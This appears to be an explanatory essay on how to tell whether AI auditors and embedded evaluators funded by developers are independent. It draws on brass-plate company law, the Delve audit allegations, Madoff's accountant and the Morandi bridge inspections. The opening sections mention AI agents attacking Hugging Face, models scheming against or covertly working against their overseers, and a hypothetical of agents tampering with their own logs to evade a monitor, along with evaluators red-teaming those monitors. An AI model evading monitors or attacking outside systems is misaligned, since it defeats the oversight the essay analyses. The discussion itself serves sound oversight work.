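# When a developer-funded AI auditor is independent only in name, and how accreditation could tell

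## What it means for an AI auditor to be independent

An AI auditor is an outside organisation that examines an AI system, or the safety practices of its developer, and gives a judgement for other people to rely on. Developers mostly choose their own auditors. They also decide how much to show them, and some pay for the work. An auditor can be legally separate from the developer, with its own name, board and bank account, while the developer still decides what it tests and publishes. People outside the two organisations would have trouble noticing this control.

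### What outside evaluators do, and why anyone relies on them

OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, those teams tested how well the model could work alone on long tasks, whether it would scheme against its overseers, and how much it could help with laboratory biology and cyberattacks. Some evaluators now test the developers' own defences as well. In March 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) described how a staff member had spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor its AI agents. That October, it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. METR also reviews Anthropic's reports assessing the risks of its own models.

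Nobody could do this work from public information. To check a developer's claim that its monitoring software catches misbehaving agents, for example, an auditor needs the software, the logs, and probably some time with the engineers who run them. The developer has decent reasons not to publish this material, since an attacker could use it to evade the monitor and a rival could copy it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for showing sensitive material to evaluators, who then share evidence and conclusions with the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that much of the detail would need expert interpretation even if companies released it. It points to financial auditors, who read a company's private records and publish conclusions that outsiders can use.

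When the public relies on an audit, it trusts the auditor instead of the developer. This is better only if the auditor would have reported any problems it found.

### The terms

An *AI evaluator* is any organisation that tests an AI system or examines a developer's safety practices. An *AI auditor* is an evaluator that judges the system or the developer against stated claims or criteria, so that others can rely on the judgement. For example, a laboratory that measures how well a model writes malicious code is an evaluator. It becomes an auditor if it also concludes that the developer's claim about its cyber safeguards holds, and publishes that conclusion for customers or regulators.

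A *third party* is a body legally separate from both the developer and the people who rely on the report. Anyone can check this legal separation on a company register.

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and question staff directly. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, itself an evaluator that wants such access, argues that this is too late. A developer may use a model internally long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's controls around the model. Apollo cites the attack that OpenAI's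 agents made in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose much too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it.

Embedding describes where evaluators sit and what they can see, but not whether they are free to disagree with their hosts. Describing that requires two more terms. A *dependent auditor* makes its own decisions but would lose money, access or prospects by displeasing the developer. A *front* presents itself as independent while the developer makes its important decisions. A front's independence is *nominal*, meaning that it is separate from the developer only in legal form.

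### One report from three kinds of auditor

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software catches at least nine in ten attempts by its AI agents to tamper with their own logs. To check this, the developer hires Larchmere Ltd, a fictional company with a registered office, a director and a signed contract. Larchmere publishes a one-page report, concluding that the claim holds because the monitor caught 93 of 100 planted attempts.

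In one version of the story, Larchmere is independent. Its staff devised the 100 attempts and chose which logs to inspect. Someone other than the developer pays the fee, and the developer cannot end the job early or affect whether Larchmere gets the next one. If the monitor had caught 60 of the attempts, Larchmere would have reported 60.

If the developer supplies half of Larchmere's income and the contract is up for renewal in spring, Larchmere is dependent. Its staff still devise the attempts and write the report, and they may do both honestly. But some test results are ambiguous. If the monitor raised the alarm ten minutes late on eight occasions, somebody has to decide whether those count as catches. The monitor caught 93 attempts if they count and 85 if they don't, and 85 is too few to support the claim. The people deciding know how their answer might affect the renewal.

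In the last version, Larchmere is a front. A manager at the developer picks the 100 attempts, decides the result and drafts the text, and Larchmere's director signs it. Larchmere may have no employees who could have run the test.

The three reports can match word for word, and they can all be true, because a monitor that a front has certified may still work well. Larchmere is also legally a third party in every version, with the same entry on the register. The versions differ in the report that would have appeared if the monitor had failed, and a single favourable report doesn't show that difference.

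Some invented numbers show how much this matters to a reader. Let the reader start out 80% confident in the developer's claim. Write *a* for the chance that the auditor passes a true claim and *b* for the chance that it passes a false one. After a favourable report, by Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence should be

0.8*a* / (0.8*a* + 0.2*b*).

Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a claim before it is audited. If an independent auditor that passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones passes it, the reader's confidence rises to about 97%. If commercial pressure leads the auditor to pass 40% of false claims, confidence rises only to about 90%. A front passes whatever its client wants passed, true or false, so its approval leaves the reader at 80%. A reader who thinks all three kinds of auditor equally likely, and cannot tell which one wrote the report, ends at about 89%. Honest auditors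 therefore lose too, because readers discount their work for the possibility that they are fronts.

Dependence concerns how much the auditor stands to lose, while control concerns who makes its decisions. If a dependent auditor always gives way, the developer is in effect deciding, regardless of the contract. The most useful evidence is therefore the auditor's conduct, above all decisions that went against the developer's wishes and stood. A dependent auditor can build up a record of such decisions, but a front can show only the disagreements its controller allows, which might include a few small ones for appearances.

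More evidence in the report would help. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that if evaluators report only a high-level verdict on a company, it is very hard for anyone to tell whether they investigated well. If they have to explain their evidence and methods, she argues, other scientists can judge them, and developers find it harder to get away with "overly-friendly evaluators". In the Larchmere case, publishing the 100 attempts would let experts see whether they were feeble, but it would not show who had chosen them.

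### Where influence enters

A developer can reach an auditor through money, through ownership and staff, and through access and publication.

Financial ties include fees, the hope of later contracts, and gifts in kind. METR relies on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which developers sell the use of their models). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for evaluation work and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool.

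An auditor's independence depends partly on who holds its shares, who appoints its directors, where its evaluators used to work or would like to work next, and whether they are friends with the developer's staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that seating auditors among a developer's employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

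Access and publication cover which models, records and people the auditor may see, and what it may then make public.

An auditor can close one of these channels and leave the others open. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed in November 2026 to a six-week pilot inside OpenAI and published the conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides whether they get any access beyond the agreed list, and may request redactions. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and will disclose which access requests OpenAI turned down. Transluce therefore makes its own judgements, but within limits that OpenAI has largely set. This arrangement falls between a front and the independent version of Larchmere, some way from either.

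A payment or a shared office can give a client mild influence over its auditor or outright control, so finding one does not establish which the client has. A client has some influence if it pays the auditor a fee, but it is running the firm if it pays every salary and approves each test plan.

### The position in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay committing the company to embed outside evaluators with continuing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar pledge the same day. By then, details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also signed up to a White House accord on working with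 outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic named Accenture on 18 September and METR on 15 October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the METR team had six people. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four were good choices but that the pledge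 was still unmet.

Google and Meta have also given outside evaluators access, though without embedding on this scale. Both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, shared their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

| Developer | Evaluator | Work | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Anthropic |
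| Anthropic | SecureBio | Evaluation | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing alignment, testing safeguards | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Mowshowitz |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Mowshowitz |
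| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Mowshowitz |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, from early December | Transluce |
| Google, Meta | METR | Risk assessment, February to March 2026 | METR |

Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work is legitimate, but outsiders should not treat it as an audit done for them.

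No public source appears to show that a developer secretly controls any AI evaluator. Even Gyges (2026), a very harsh critic, does not allege this. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR is not, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, the free tokens it receives, and Anthropic's ability to withdraw access at any time. Gyges also finds Amodei's comparison to bank supervision absurd, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. If all these charges are fair, METR is a dependent and badly compromised auditor, but none of them amounts to Anthropic choosing METR's findings. METR's conduct also counts against that idea, because in November it told readers of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR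 found most informative.

The lack of any known case offers limited reassurance, because a competent front would also go unnoticed. It therefore matters whether present arrangements would reveal one. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues observed that developers usually grant access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Several evaluators have since become more open. Transluce has published its terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. These accounts are useful because outsiders can hold both sides to them. But they come from the parties whose relationship is in question, and a front could publish equally detailed terms. To detect a front, someone would have to look beyond the published terms and check who pays the staff, who wrote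 the tests and who approved the final draft.

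## How a brass-plate firm looks independent, and how the law tests for substance

Tax authorities, financial regulators and judges have long had to decide whether a company with valid papers has any substance beyond them. Many of their cases concern brass-plate firms, which are legally valid companies with little more than a registered name and address in the place where they claim to operate. The term comes from the nameplate at the registered office, which may be the only physical sign of the company there.

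### How to build one

Suppose the developer in the Larchmere example wants a front and asks a lawyer to incorporate Larchmere Ltd. The company register then shows a company number, a date of formation and a legal person that can sign contracts and open a bank account, but not who instructed the lawyer or paid the bill. The date is a small clue, since a company formed a month before its first audit has no history of its own.

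Larchmere needs a registered office, which is its official address for legal notices. In the UK a company can do its business elsewhere, and law firms, accountants and incorporation agents sell the use of their addresses. A corporate service provider, which specialises in this, may have hundreds of companies at one address. An outsider sees a respectable address but cannot tell from the register whether anyone from Larchmere has ever worked there.

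The service provider can also supply a nominee director, who holds the post on paper and follows someone else's instructions. English law requires every director to exercise independent judgement, but outsiders can see little evidence when a director simply signs whatever arrives by email. In Ireland, individual employees of service providers have sat on the boards of hundreds of financing companies, so they probably had little time for each one. A nominee shareholder can likewise hold Larchmere's shares for someone else. An outsider finds names with no connection to the developer and can't see the private agreements behind them.

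Next, the firm needs a name and some credentials. "Larchmere AI Assurance" sounds like a testing organisation, and nothing in the name points to an AI company. The website might list two professors as advisers, a certificate that a sister company earned, and the biographies of subcontractors. All of these can be genuine, but the reader can't tell whether any of these people worked on the audit, or for how many hours.

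Finally, Larchmere signs a contract to have the developer's staff or an affiliate run the tests and draft the report, which Larchmere's director then signs. Readers see the report on Larchmere's letterhead, but not the contract, the earlier drafts or the message in which a manager at the developer approved the conclusion.

Only this last step makes Larchmere a front. Honest firms take most of the other steps too. A two-person evaluator may rent an address because both founders work from home, and banks openly use companies with no staff to hold pools of loans. An assessor who finds a shared address or a professional director therefore has a reason to ask questions, but hasn't yet found anything wrong.

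### A missing link to a place is not control by someone else

A "brass-plate" company has only a weak link to the place where it is registered, but the term doesn't specify who runs it. In the European Court of Justice case *Inspire Art* (2003), for example, the art dealer Inspire Art Ltd had its registered office in Folkestone, England, but its branch was in Amsterdam and its sole director, who could act alone, lived in The Hague. The Amsterdam Chamber of Commerce wanted to register it as a "formally foreign company". Dutch law imposed extra duties on such companies, including minimum capital of €18,000 and personal liability for directors until the company had met the capital rules.

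The Court ruled against the Dutch law. Founders may choose the EU country whose company law suits them best and trade in another, even to avoid stricter rules at home. The authorities must prove abuse or fraud case by case, and the fact that a company does no business where it is registered is not enough by itself.

Inspire Art was thus a brass-plate firm in England, but nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone other than its director ran it. Conversely, a developer's testing subsidiary might have forty staff in the city where it is registered while its parent makes every important decision. For an AI auditor, the danger is control by the developer. Brass-plate features matter because they can hide that control, and because if nobody works at a firm, someone outside it must be making its decisions.

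The Court also gave weight to the fact that Inspire Art presented itself as an English company, so its creditors had fair warning that Dutch capital rules did not protect them. An auditor that is only a front could not use that defence, because it hides what readers of its audits most need to know, which is that it is not independent.

### What judges count as substance

The European Court of Justice's *Cadbury Schweppes and Cadbury Schweppes Overseas* (2006) set out how to recognise an empty company. The UK taxed British parent companies on the profits of foreign subsidiaries they controlled if those subsidiaries paid less than three quarters of the tax they would have paid in the UK. Cadbury Schweppes, a British confectionery and drinks group with subsidiaries in Ireland, objected to the tax.

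The Court held that the UK could apply such a tax within the EU only to "wholly artificial arrangements" meant to escape tax. A wish to save tax is not enough to prove an arrangement artificial. Objective circumstances must also show that the subsidiary is not really established in the other country or does no genuine business there. The evidence must be facts that third parties can check, in particular how far the subsidiary physically exists in "premises, staff and equipment". The Court named the "letterbox" or "front" subsidiary as a likely example of an artificial one. It also held that the parent must have a chance to prove the business genuine, since it is best placed to do so. Under the ruling, a subsidiary is not artificial merely because its parent could have done the same work at home.

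The website worker-participation.eu interprets *Cadbury Schweppes* as a step away from *Centros*, the 1999 judgment that the Court had followed in *Inspire Art*. The rulings are in tension, but they address different questions. *Inspire Art* concerned whether a country could impose its own company law on a foreign company trading there, while *Cadbury Schweppes* concerned when a country could tax a parent company on its subsidiary's profits.

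An assessor of AI auditors could follow *Cadbury Schweppes* in relying on checkable facts, giving less weight to motive, and requiring the firm to produce its own records. But the Court took the parent company's control for granted, because the British law applied to "controlled foreign companies". A subsidiary wholly owned by Cadbury Schweppes could pass if it had an office and people doing real work. The same test would not establish who directed an audit, which its readers need to know.

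### Who takes the decisions

EU rules on investment funds come closer. A fund manager in Luxembourg may hire a firm in New York to choose the fund's investments. If it hands over too much, regulators treat it as a "letter-box entity" and no longer as the fund's manager. The regulation, available on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, describes four situations, and any one of them is enough:

- The manager no longer has the expertise and resources to supervise the work it has handed over.
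- It can no longer take decisions in key areas that belong to senior management.
- It has lost its contractual rights to inspect the outside firm, get access to it or give it instructions, or cannot use those rights in practice.
- It has handed over far more of the investment management than it still does itself.

The third situation is particularly useful because a right that exists only in the contract is not enough for the manager to pass the test. For the fourth, regulators consider the kinds of task outsourced, the amount, and whether the outside firm belongs to the same corporate group. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/927* (2024) states that the share of assets under outside management is not, on its own, evidence of whether a manager has adequate substance.

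That directive also requires that at least two people who live in the EU run the manager full time. The AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, interprets full time as 36 hours a week. According to AIMA, a trade association for fund managers, member states had until 16 April 2026 to put the directive into national law. The requirement is modest, but a professional director who sits on hundreds of boards could not meet it.

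In December 2021, the European Commission tried to write a general checklist in a draft tax directive known as Unshell. It targeted companies that met three conditions over the previous two tax years: more than 75% of their revenue came from sources such as interest, dividends and royalties, most of their income or certain assets crossed borders, and they outsourced both daily administration and decisions on significant functions. Companies with at least five full-time staff of their own doing the relevant work were exempt.

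A company within these limits would have had to declare whether it had premises for its exclusive use and an active bank account of its own in the EU. It would also have needed either a suitable director or most of its employees to live within reach. The director had to have the authority to take the relevant decisions and regularly use it "actively and independently". If any item was missing, the tax authority would have presumed that the company lacked substance. The company could have rebutted this by showing that it had kept control of its business and borne the risks, with evidence about its employees' decision-making power and where it took its decisions.

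The draft's rule on directors transfers badly to auditors. It disqualified directors who also worked for unrelated companies, which was a sensible way to exclude professional nominees, but it let them work for the parent. That is reasonable in tax law, because corporate groups often share directors. For an AI auditor, though, a director with posts at four unrelated companies is less worrying than one on the developer's payroll.

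Unshell never became law because member states could not agree on it. Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *ATAD 3 / Unshell Directive proposal officially dropped!* (2025) reports that it was abandoned in June 2025. According to Macfarlanes' *European Commission's tax simplification package*, a law firm's note, the Commission confirmed the withdrawal in October 2025 and then left the substance tests out of its June 2026 tax package, apparently to avoid delaying the package. Tax authorities have therefore never used the full checklist, and nobody knows how many honest companies it would have flagged. The number of shell entities in the EU is also unknown, partly because there is no common definition, according to a European Parliament summary of the proposal.

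### Looking for the owner

A company can have staff and premises and still conceal who is behind it, so governments created registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, regardless of whose name is on the shares. Under EU anti-money-laundering law, a stake of more than 25% is a sign of ownership, and control by other means also counts.

A developer may arrange its holdings to stay below an ownership threshold. Suppose it holds 60% of an investment company, which holds 40% of Larchmere. Multiplying the two gives the developer 24%, just under the threshold. The European Commission anticipated this in Unshell's definition of associated companies, which treats anyone with more than half of the voting rights as holding 100%, so the developer's stake counts as 40%. The definition also adds together the holdings of people who act in concert, although an authority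 has to discover that they are doing so.

Beneficial-ownership rules can also fail to reveal that a large AI developer owns an auditor. Under EU law, a beneficial owner must be a human being. If a developer owns all of Larchmere but no individual owns more than a quarter of the developer, there may be nobody to name, and Larchmere then reports its senior managers instead. Someone searching for Larchmere's beneficial owner could find Larchmere's own director. The ordinary list of shareholders would still name the developer, unless a nominee held the shares.

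The registers also rely heavily on companies' own reports. The UK began compulsory identity checks for directors and owners only in November 2025, and these confirm that a person exists but not whose instructions they follow. Access has also become harder. In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down, on privacy grounds, the rule that opened these registers to the general public, so outsiders may have to show a legitimate interest. In March 2025 the United States exempted companies formed there from its federal reporting rule.

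Even a complete and public register could miss a front. A developer could own no part of Larchmere and still control it through a contract that lets the developer approve every test plan. In principle this might count as control by other means, but the register would show it only if Larchmere admitted it.

### Questions for an AI auditor

An assessor could start by finding out who hired the people who ran the tests, who pays them and who could dismiss them. Payroll records and contracts are better evidence of this than biographies on a website. The fund rules on EUR-Lex offer a model. Under them, outside valuers, the firms that price a fund's assets, must on request give written evidence of their staff, technical resources and the procedures that protect their independence. If a developer's engineers help with an AI audit, the assessor would also want to know whether the auditor's own staff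 understand the tests well enough to spot a bad one.

One test of independence is who can overrule the lead auditor, for example on whether Larchmere's eight late alarms counted as catches. The contract may give that decision to the lead auditor, but the drafts and messages would show whether someone at the developer changed it. The conclusion can still be independent if the developer has a right to remove confidential details, but not if it has a right to approve the conclusion.

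A developer that holds the only copy of the test plan, logs and results can end a dispute by closing the auditor's account. Similarly, under fund regulators' rules, outsourcing prevents effective supervision if the manager, its auditors or the authorities cannot access the relevant data and premises. An embedded evaluator may have to leave sensitive logs with the developer, but it can still keep its own test plan and notes and negotiate a right to reopen the logs after a disagreement.

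The assessor should also ask how many clients the auditor has, and whether it could survive losing the largest. Suppose Larchmere earns and spends £2 million a year, gets half its income from one developer and has £500,000 in reserve. If the developer leaves and costs stay the same, the reserve lasts six months. Larchmere is therefore dependent on the developer, but that doesn't make it a front. A firm with many clients could still be a front, since it could sign whatever each client drafted.

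### Where the comparison fails

The table compares two fictional auditors. The developer secretly controls one of them, and the other is honest.

| | Well-staffed front | Small honest evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Leased laboratory | Virtual office |
| Testers | 40 employees | Two founders and six contractors |
| Equipment | Its own servers | Rented computing |
| Director | Local, qualified, full time | Lives abroad, works part time |
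| Who settles the conclusion | The developer | The lead auditor |

A tax inspector would be satisfied with the front and suspicious of the honest evaluator. A large developer could easily afford to buy everything above the last row. The front's staff may even do excellent tests and believe they are independent, while the director quietly changes the few conclusions that matter to the developer. The fund rules on senior decisions directly address the last row. But the front's director has full authority on paper, so an assessor who reads only the contracts would pass the firm.

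Embedded evaluation makes the physical tests even less useful, because the evaluators use the developer's premises and often its computers. Under the *Cadbury Schweppes* standard, they might appear to lack substance even if they reached their conclusions independently. Staff and equipment are still worth checking, because this would expose the most basic fronts, which lack the means to run the tests they report and so almost certainly did not run them.

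Unlike readers of an AI audit, tax inspectors can also demand records and ask foreign authorities for more. A company that cannot prove its substance may pay more tax.

Unshell would also have judged a company one tax year at a time, but an auditor's independence can change from one job to the next. An auditor can decide freely on nine jobs and take orders on the tenth, with the same staff, office and bank account throughout, so the assessor would need the working papers from the tenth job.

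## Cases where the outside checker was a stamp or an affiliate

An auditor's working papers can show who decided its conclusions, but outsiders rarely get to read them. In late 2025, outsiders got something similar when a spreadsheet leaked with links to hundreds of draft audit reports for customers of a startup called Delve. People still dispute what the drafts prove. There has been more time to examine three older cases, from finance, road safety and tobacco research.

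### Delve and its auditors

Delve sells software that helps companies show customers that they handle data securely. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build it, and the company quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Many of Delve's customers wanted a SOC 2 report, which large companies often demand before they buy software. To produce one, a certified public accountant tests a company's security controls, such as its rules for deleting old customer data, and gives an opinion on them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for this work.

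Delve is not an accounting firm, so it can't give that opinion. On paper, the customer described its own controls, Delve gathered the evidence, and an outside audit firm tested the controls and signed the opinion. Customers could bring their own auditor or use one from Delve's network. *Our response to the Delve compliance report*, a statement by the Delve customer Scape, described Accorp, a firm in that network, as peer-reviewed by the AICPA. In a peer review, other accountants check a sample of a firm's work.

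Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reported that on 18 March 2026 an anonymous author calling themselves Deepdelver accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and having audit firms sign them. The author claimed to work for a Delve customer and to have pooled evidence with staff at other customers. According to *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), over the previous six months more than 99% of Delve's clients had gone through either Accorp or a second firm, Gradient, which certified companies against the international security standard ISO 27001.

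Delve told customers that its auditors were based in the United States. When the author looked up Accorp's American addresses, one was a small office where an individual accountant worked under another name, and the rest appeared to be virtual offices or fakes. One of Gradient's two addresses belonged to a registered agent, which receives legal mail for many companies, and the other was a home. The author concluded that both firms operated from India. If so, they had only a nominal presence in America and Delve misdescribed them, but their location doesn't show who decided the audit results.

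The flow of clients doesn't show it either. The 99% figure is the share of Delve's clients who went to the two firms. The author does not give the share of the firms' clients who came from Delve, which is what we would need to know how much the firms depended on Delve. The price is more suggestive. One of Gradient's directors offered the author a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate together for under $2,000, which would not pay for many hours of testing.

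#### What the leaked reports contained

Of the 575 leaked files, 494 were SOC 2 reports, and 493 of those contained the same sentence about scanning devices for malicious software. This alone is weak evidence, because companies with similar systems often adopt the same standard controls and wouldn't be expected to describe them in new words.

The unfinished drafts are harder to explain, because some already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the customer had supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature. In one row of the spreadsheet, somebody had typed "g" into almost every field, apparently to try out the software, and the matching file was an independent auditor's report on a company named "g". Another draft had the cover of a different audit firm, Accorian, but Accorp's licence number below the opinion.

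In a "Type II" examination, the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period, here about three months. Some controls can't be tested unless a particular event occurs. For example, an auditor can't check how a company deletes departing customers' data if no customers depart. All 259 Type II reports gave this reason for not testing that control. All 259 also reported no security incidents, in a sentence with the same missing word, and no significant changes to staff or their roles.

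This would be unlikely if auditors had looked, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each company had a 99% chance of keeping every customer for three months, independently of the others. The chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. At a more realistic 90% each, it would be about one in 700 billion. A shared template can't explain why 259 different companies had the same results for the quarter, though it can explain why their reports describe the same test.

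The main weakness in this evidence is that the files were drafts. If auditors later replaced the placeholder results with real ones, the drafts would be sloppy but harmless. The author therefore compared drafts with finished reports that customers had published. For a company called Ziina, the only difference was Accorp's digital signature, and the author states that the other reports had not changed either. If that is right, the auditors altered nothing, though they might still have run every test and agreed with every prewritten answer. Only their working papers could rule that out, but the 259 loyal customer bases make it hard to believe.

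#### Delve's answer

Delve denies the central charge. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for customers to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. The company also says that its templates come from the auditors, that the audit firms are established and accredited, and that reports overlap because everyone uses the same standards.

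This addresses the shared wording, but it doesn't explain why the drafts contained test results before anyone had done any testing, or why those results remained in finished reports. Even if an auditor wrote the original template, an opinion written before a company is audited is not an opinion on that company.

Kaushik was more apologetic in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He wrote that Delve had fallen short of its own standards and was removing some firms from its network, offering customers free re-audits, and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". He also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it for a smear campaign. He accused the author of cherry-picking, for instance by highlighting one manual integration and ignoring more than 600 automated tests.

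The theft, if it happened, matters more for judging the author's motives than for judging the files. Kaushik confirmed that the leaked document was genuine when he called it "our audit tracking spreadsheet". His account of how it got out has also changed. In December, when an anonymous email first told customers about the leak, he wrote to them that human error had made the document public.

#### What anyone has found since

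No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegations. Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, dropped the company. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate. Delve is also a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires gig workers to train AI. The suit names Delve because it had certified another firm involved, ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reported. None of this establishes that the audits were false.

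Accountants were already worried about such arrangements before the accusation. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published that February, described software vendors that build networks of small audit firms, some with overseas operations, and promise reports within weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said "you can compare any five" template reports and find them identical apart from the logo. The article did not name Delve.

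The AICPA has since adopted much the same test. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the AICPA now tells its peer reviewers to look for firms whose reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical from client to client. Such work counts as "nonconforming", meaning it breaks professional standards in important ways, though the guidance names no firm. When reviewers suspect a problem, they will often pull about five reports from different partners at the firm and compare them. The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early in the process, starting in June 2026.

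The guidance also acknowledges that reading a single file is often not enough. A report copied from a template looks tailored until someone compares it with another. Each Delve customer normally saw only its own report, because the profession restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know the system they cover. The audit firms and Delve could compare reports, but they had little reason to complain.

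A customer could still have asked useful questions. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends confirming that the auditor designed its own tests and did not receive drafted conclusions from the software vendor. It also suggests asking what the auditor can access and at what stage. Asking about timing is useful because an honest auditor has no conclusion to show on the first day.

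### Bernard Madoff's accountant

Friehling & Horowitz, a small accounting firm in New City, New York, was the auditor of Bernard Madoff's investment company from 1991 to 2008. The firm had its own office and a licensed accountant, David Friehling, and Madoff owned no part of it. During those years, Madoff's company was running the largest known Ponzi scheme. Madoff paid departing investors with money from new ones, and the shares on his customers' statements did not exist.

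Friehling had financial reasons to keep Madoff happy. Federal prosecutors said Madoff paid the firm between $12,000 and $14,500 a month from 2004 to 2007, a lot for a practice with one active accountant. Friehling and his family also held investment accounts with Madoff. Auditing rules forbid such investments because they give an auditor a stake in the client's survival.

Every year, Friehling's firm signed an opinion that Madoff's accounts followed accounting standards and that it had audited them properly. In a fraud complaint filed against Friehling in March 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that he had done nothing resembling an audit and had not even checked that the securities existed. He could have checked by asking the central depository that holds most American shares, and the answer would have ended the scheme.

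Friehling pleaded guilty to fraud and other charges that November, so the failure to audit is established. He said he had not known about the Ponzi scheme, and prosecutors did not claim that he had. His own family had lost money with Madoff, which fits his account. In 2015, after he had cooperated with prosecutors for years, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. An auditor can be a rubber stamp without knowing about the fraud, and Madoff was probably safer with an accountant who trusted him than with one who was in on the crime.

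Madoff's confession exposed the firm. During the 2008 financial crisis, investors asked for about $7 billion back. Madoff could not pay, told his sons the truth in December, and was arrested the next day. At the time, his customers' statements showed a total of about $65 billion.

Some people had decided against investing earlier. Aksia, a company that advises investors on hedge funds, looked into Friehling & Horowitz and learned that it had a 13-by-18-foot office and three people: Friehling, a secretary, and a partner in his late seventies who lived in Florida. Aksia told its clients not to invest. It had shown that this firm could not have audited a business of that size, which was reason enough to stay out even without proof that the audits were false.

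Peer review, the profession's own check, failed because Friehling's firm told the AICPA for years that it did no audits. New York did not then require peer review either. Yet the firm's name was on audit reports that Madoff sent to customers and filed with the SEC. Anyone who compared those reports with what the firm told the AICPA would have seen that one or the other was false.

### SPEA and the Morandi bridge

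On 14 August 2018, part of the Morandi motorway bridge in Genoa collapsed, killing 43 people. Autostrade per l'Italia, a private company, operated the bridge under a concession from the Italian state. A separate company, SPEA Engineering, inspected it. SPEA had its own management and engineers, and it was supposed to report what needed repair to Autostrade and, through Autostrade, to the transport ministry.

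Autostrade and SPEA belonged to the same group. Atlantia, a holding company, owned 88% of Autostrade and 60% of SPEA. Autostrade owned another 20% of SPEA, and Rome's airport company, also part of the group, owned the rest. If SPEA found a serious defect, the group had to pay for the repair and might lose tolls while traffic stopped. Atlantia disclosed the shareholdings in its published accounts, so SPEA was an affiliate and not a front in the strict sense, but the public needed someone from outside the group to do its job.

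SPEA's engineers signed regular reports that graded the defects they found on each structure. In September 2019, in an inquiry that grew out of the collapse, a judge placed three people under house arrest and suspended six others from work, on suspicion that staff at the two companies had falsified or softened reports on other viaducts. Court-appointed experts found that steel cables inside one of the Morandi bridge's concrete stays had corroded. They believed that proper checks, followed by repairs, would very probably have prevented the collapse. The defendants argue that the cause was a hidden construction flaw that inspectors could not have found.

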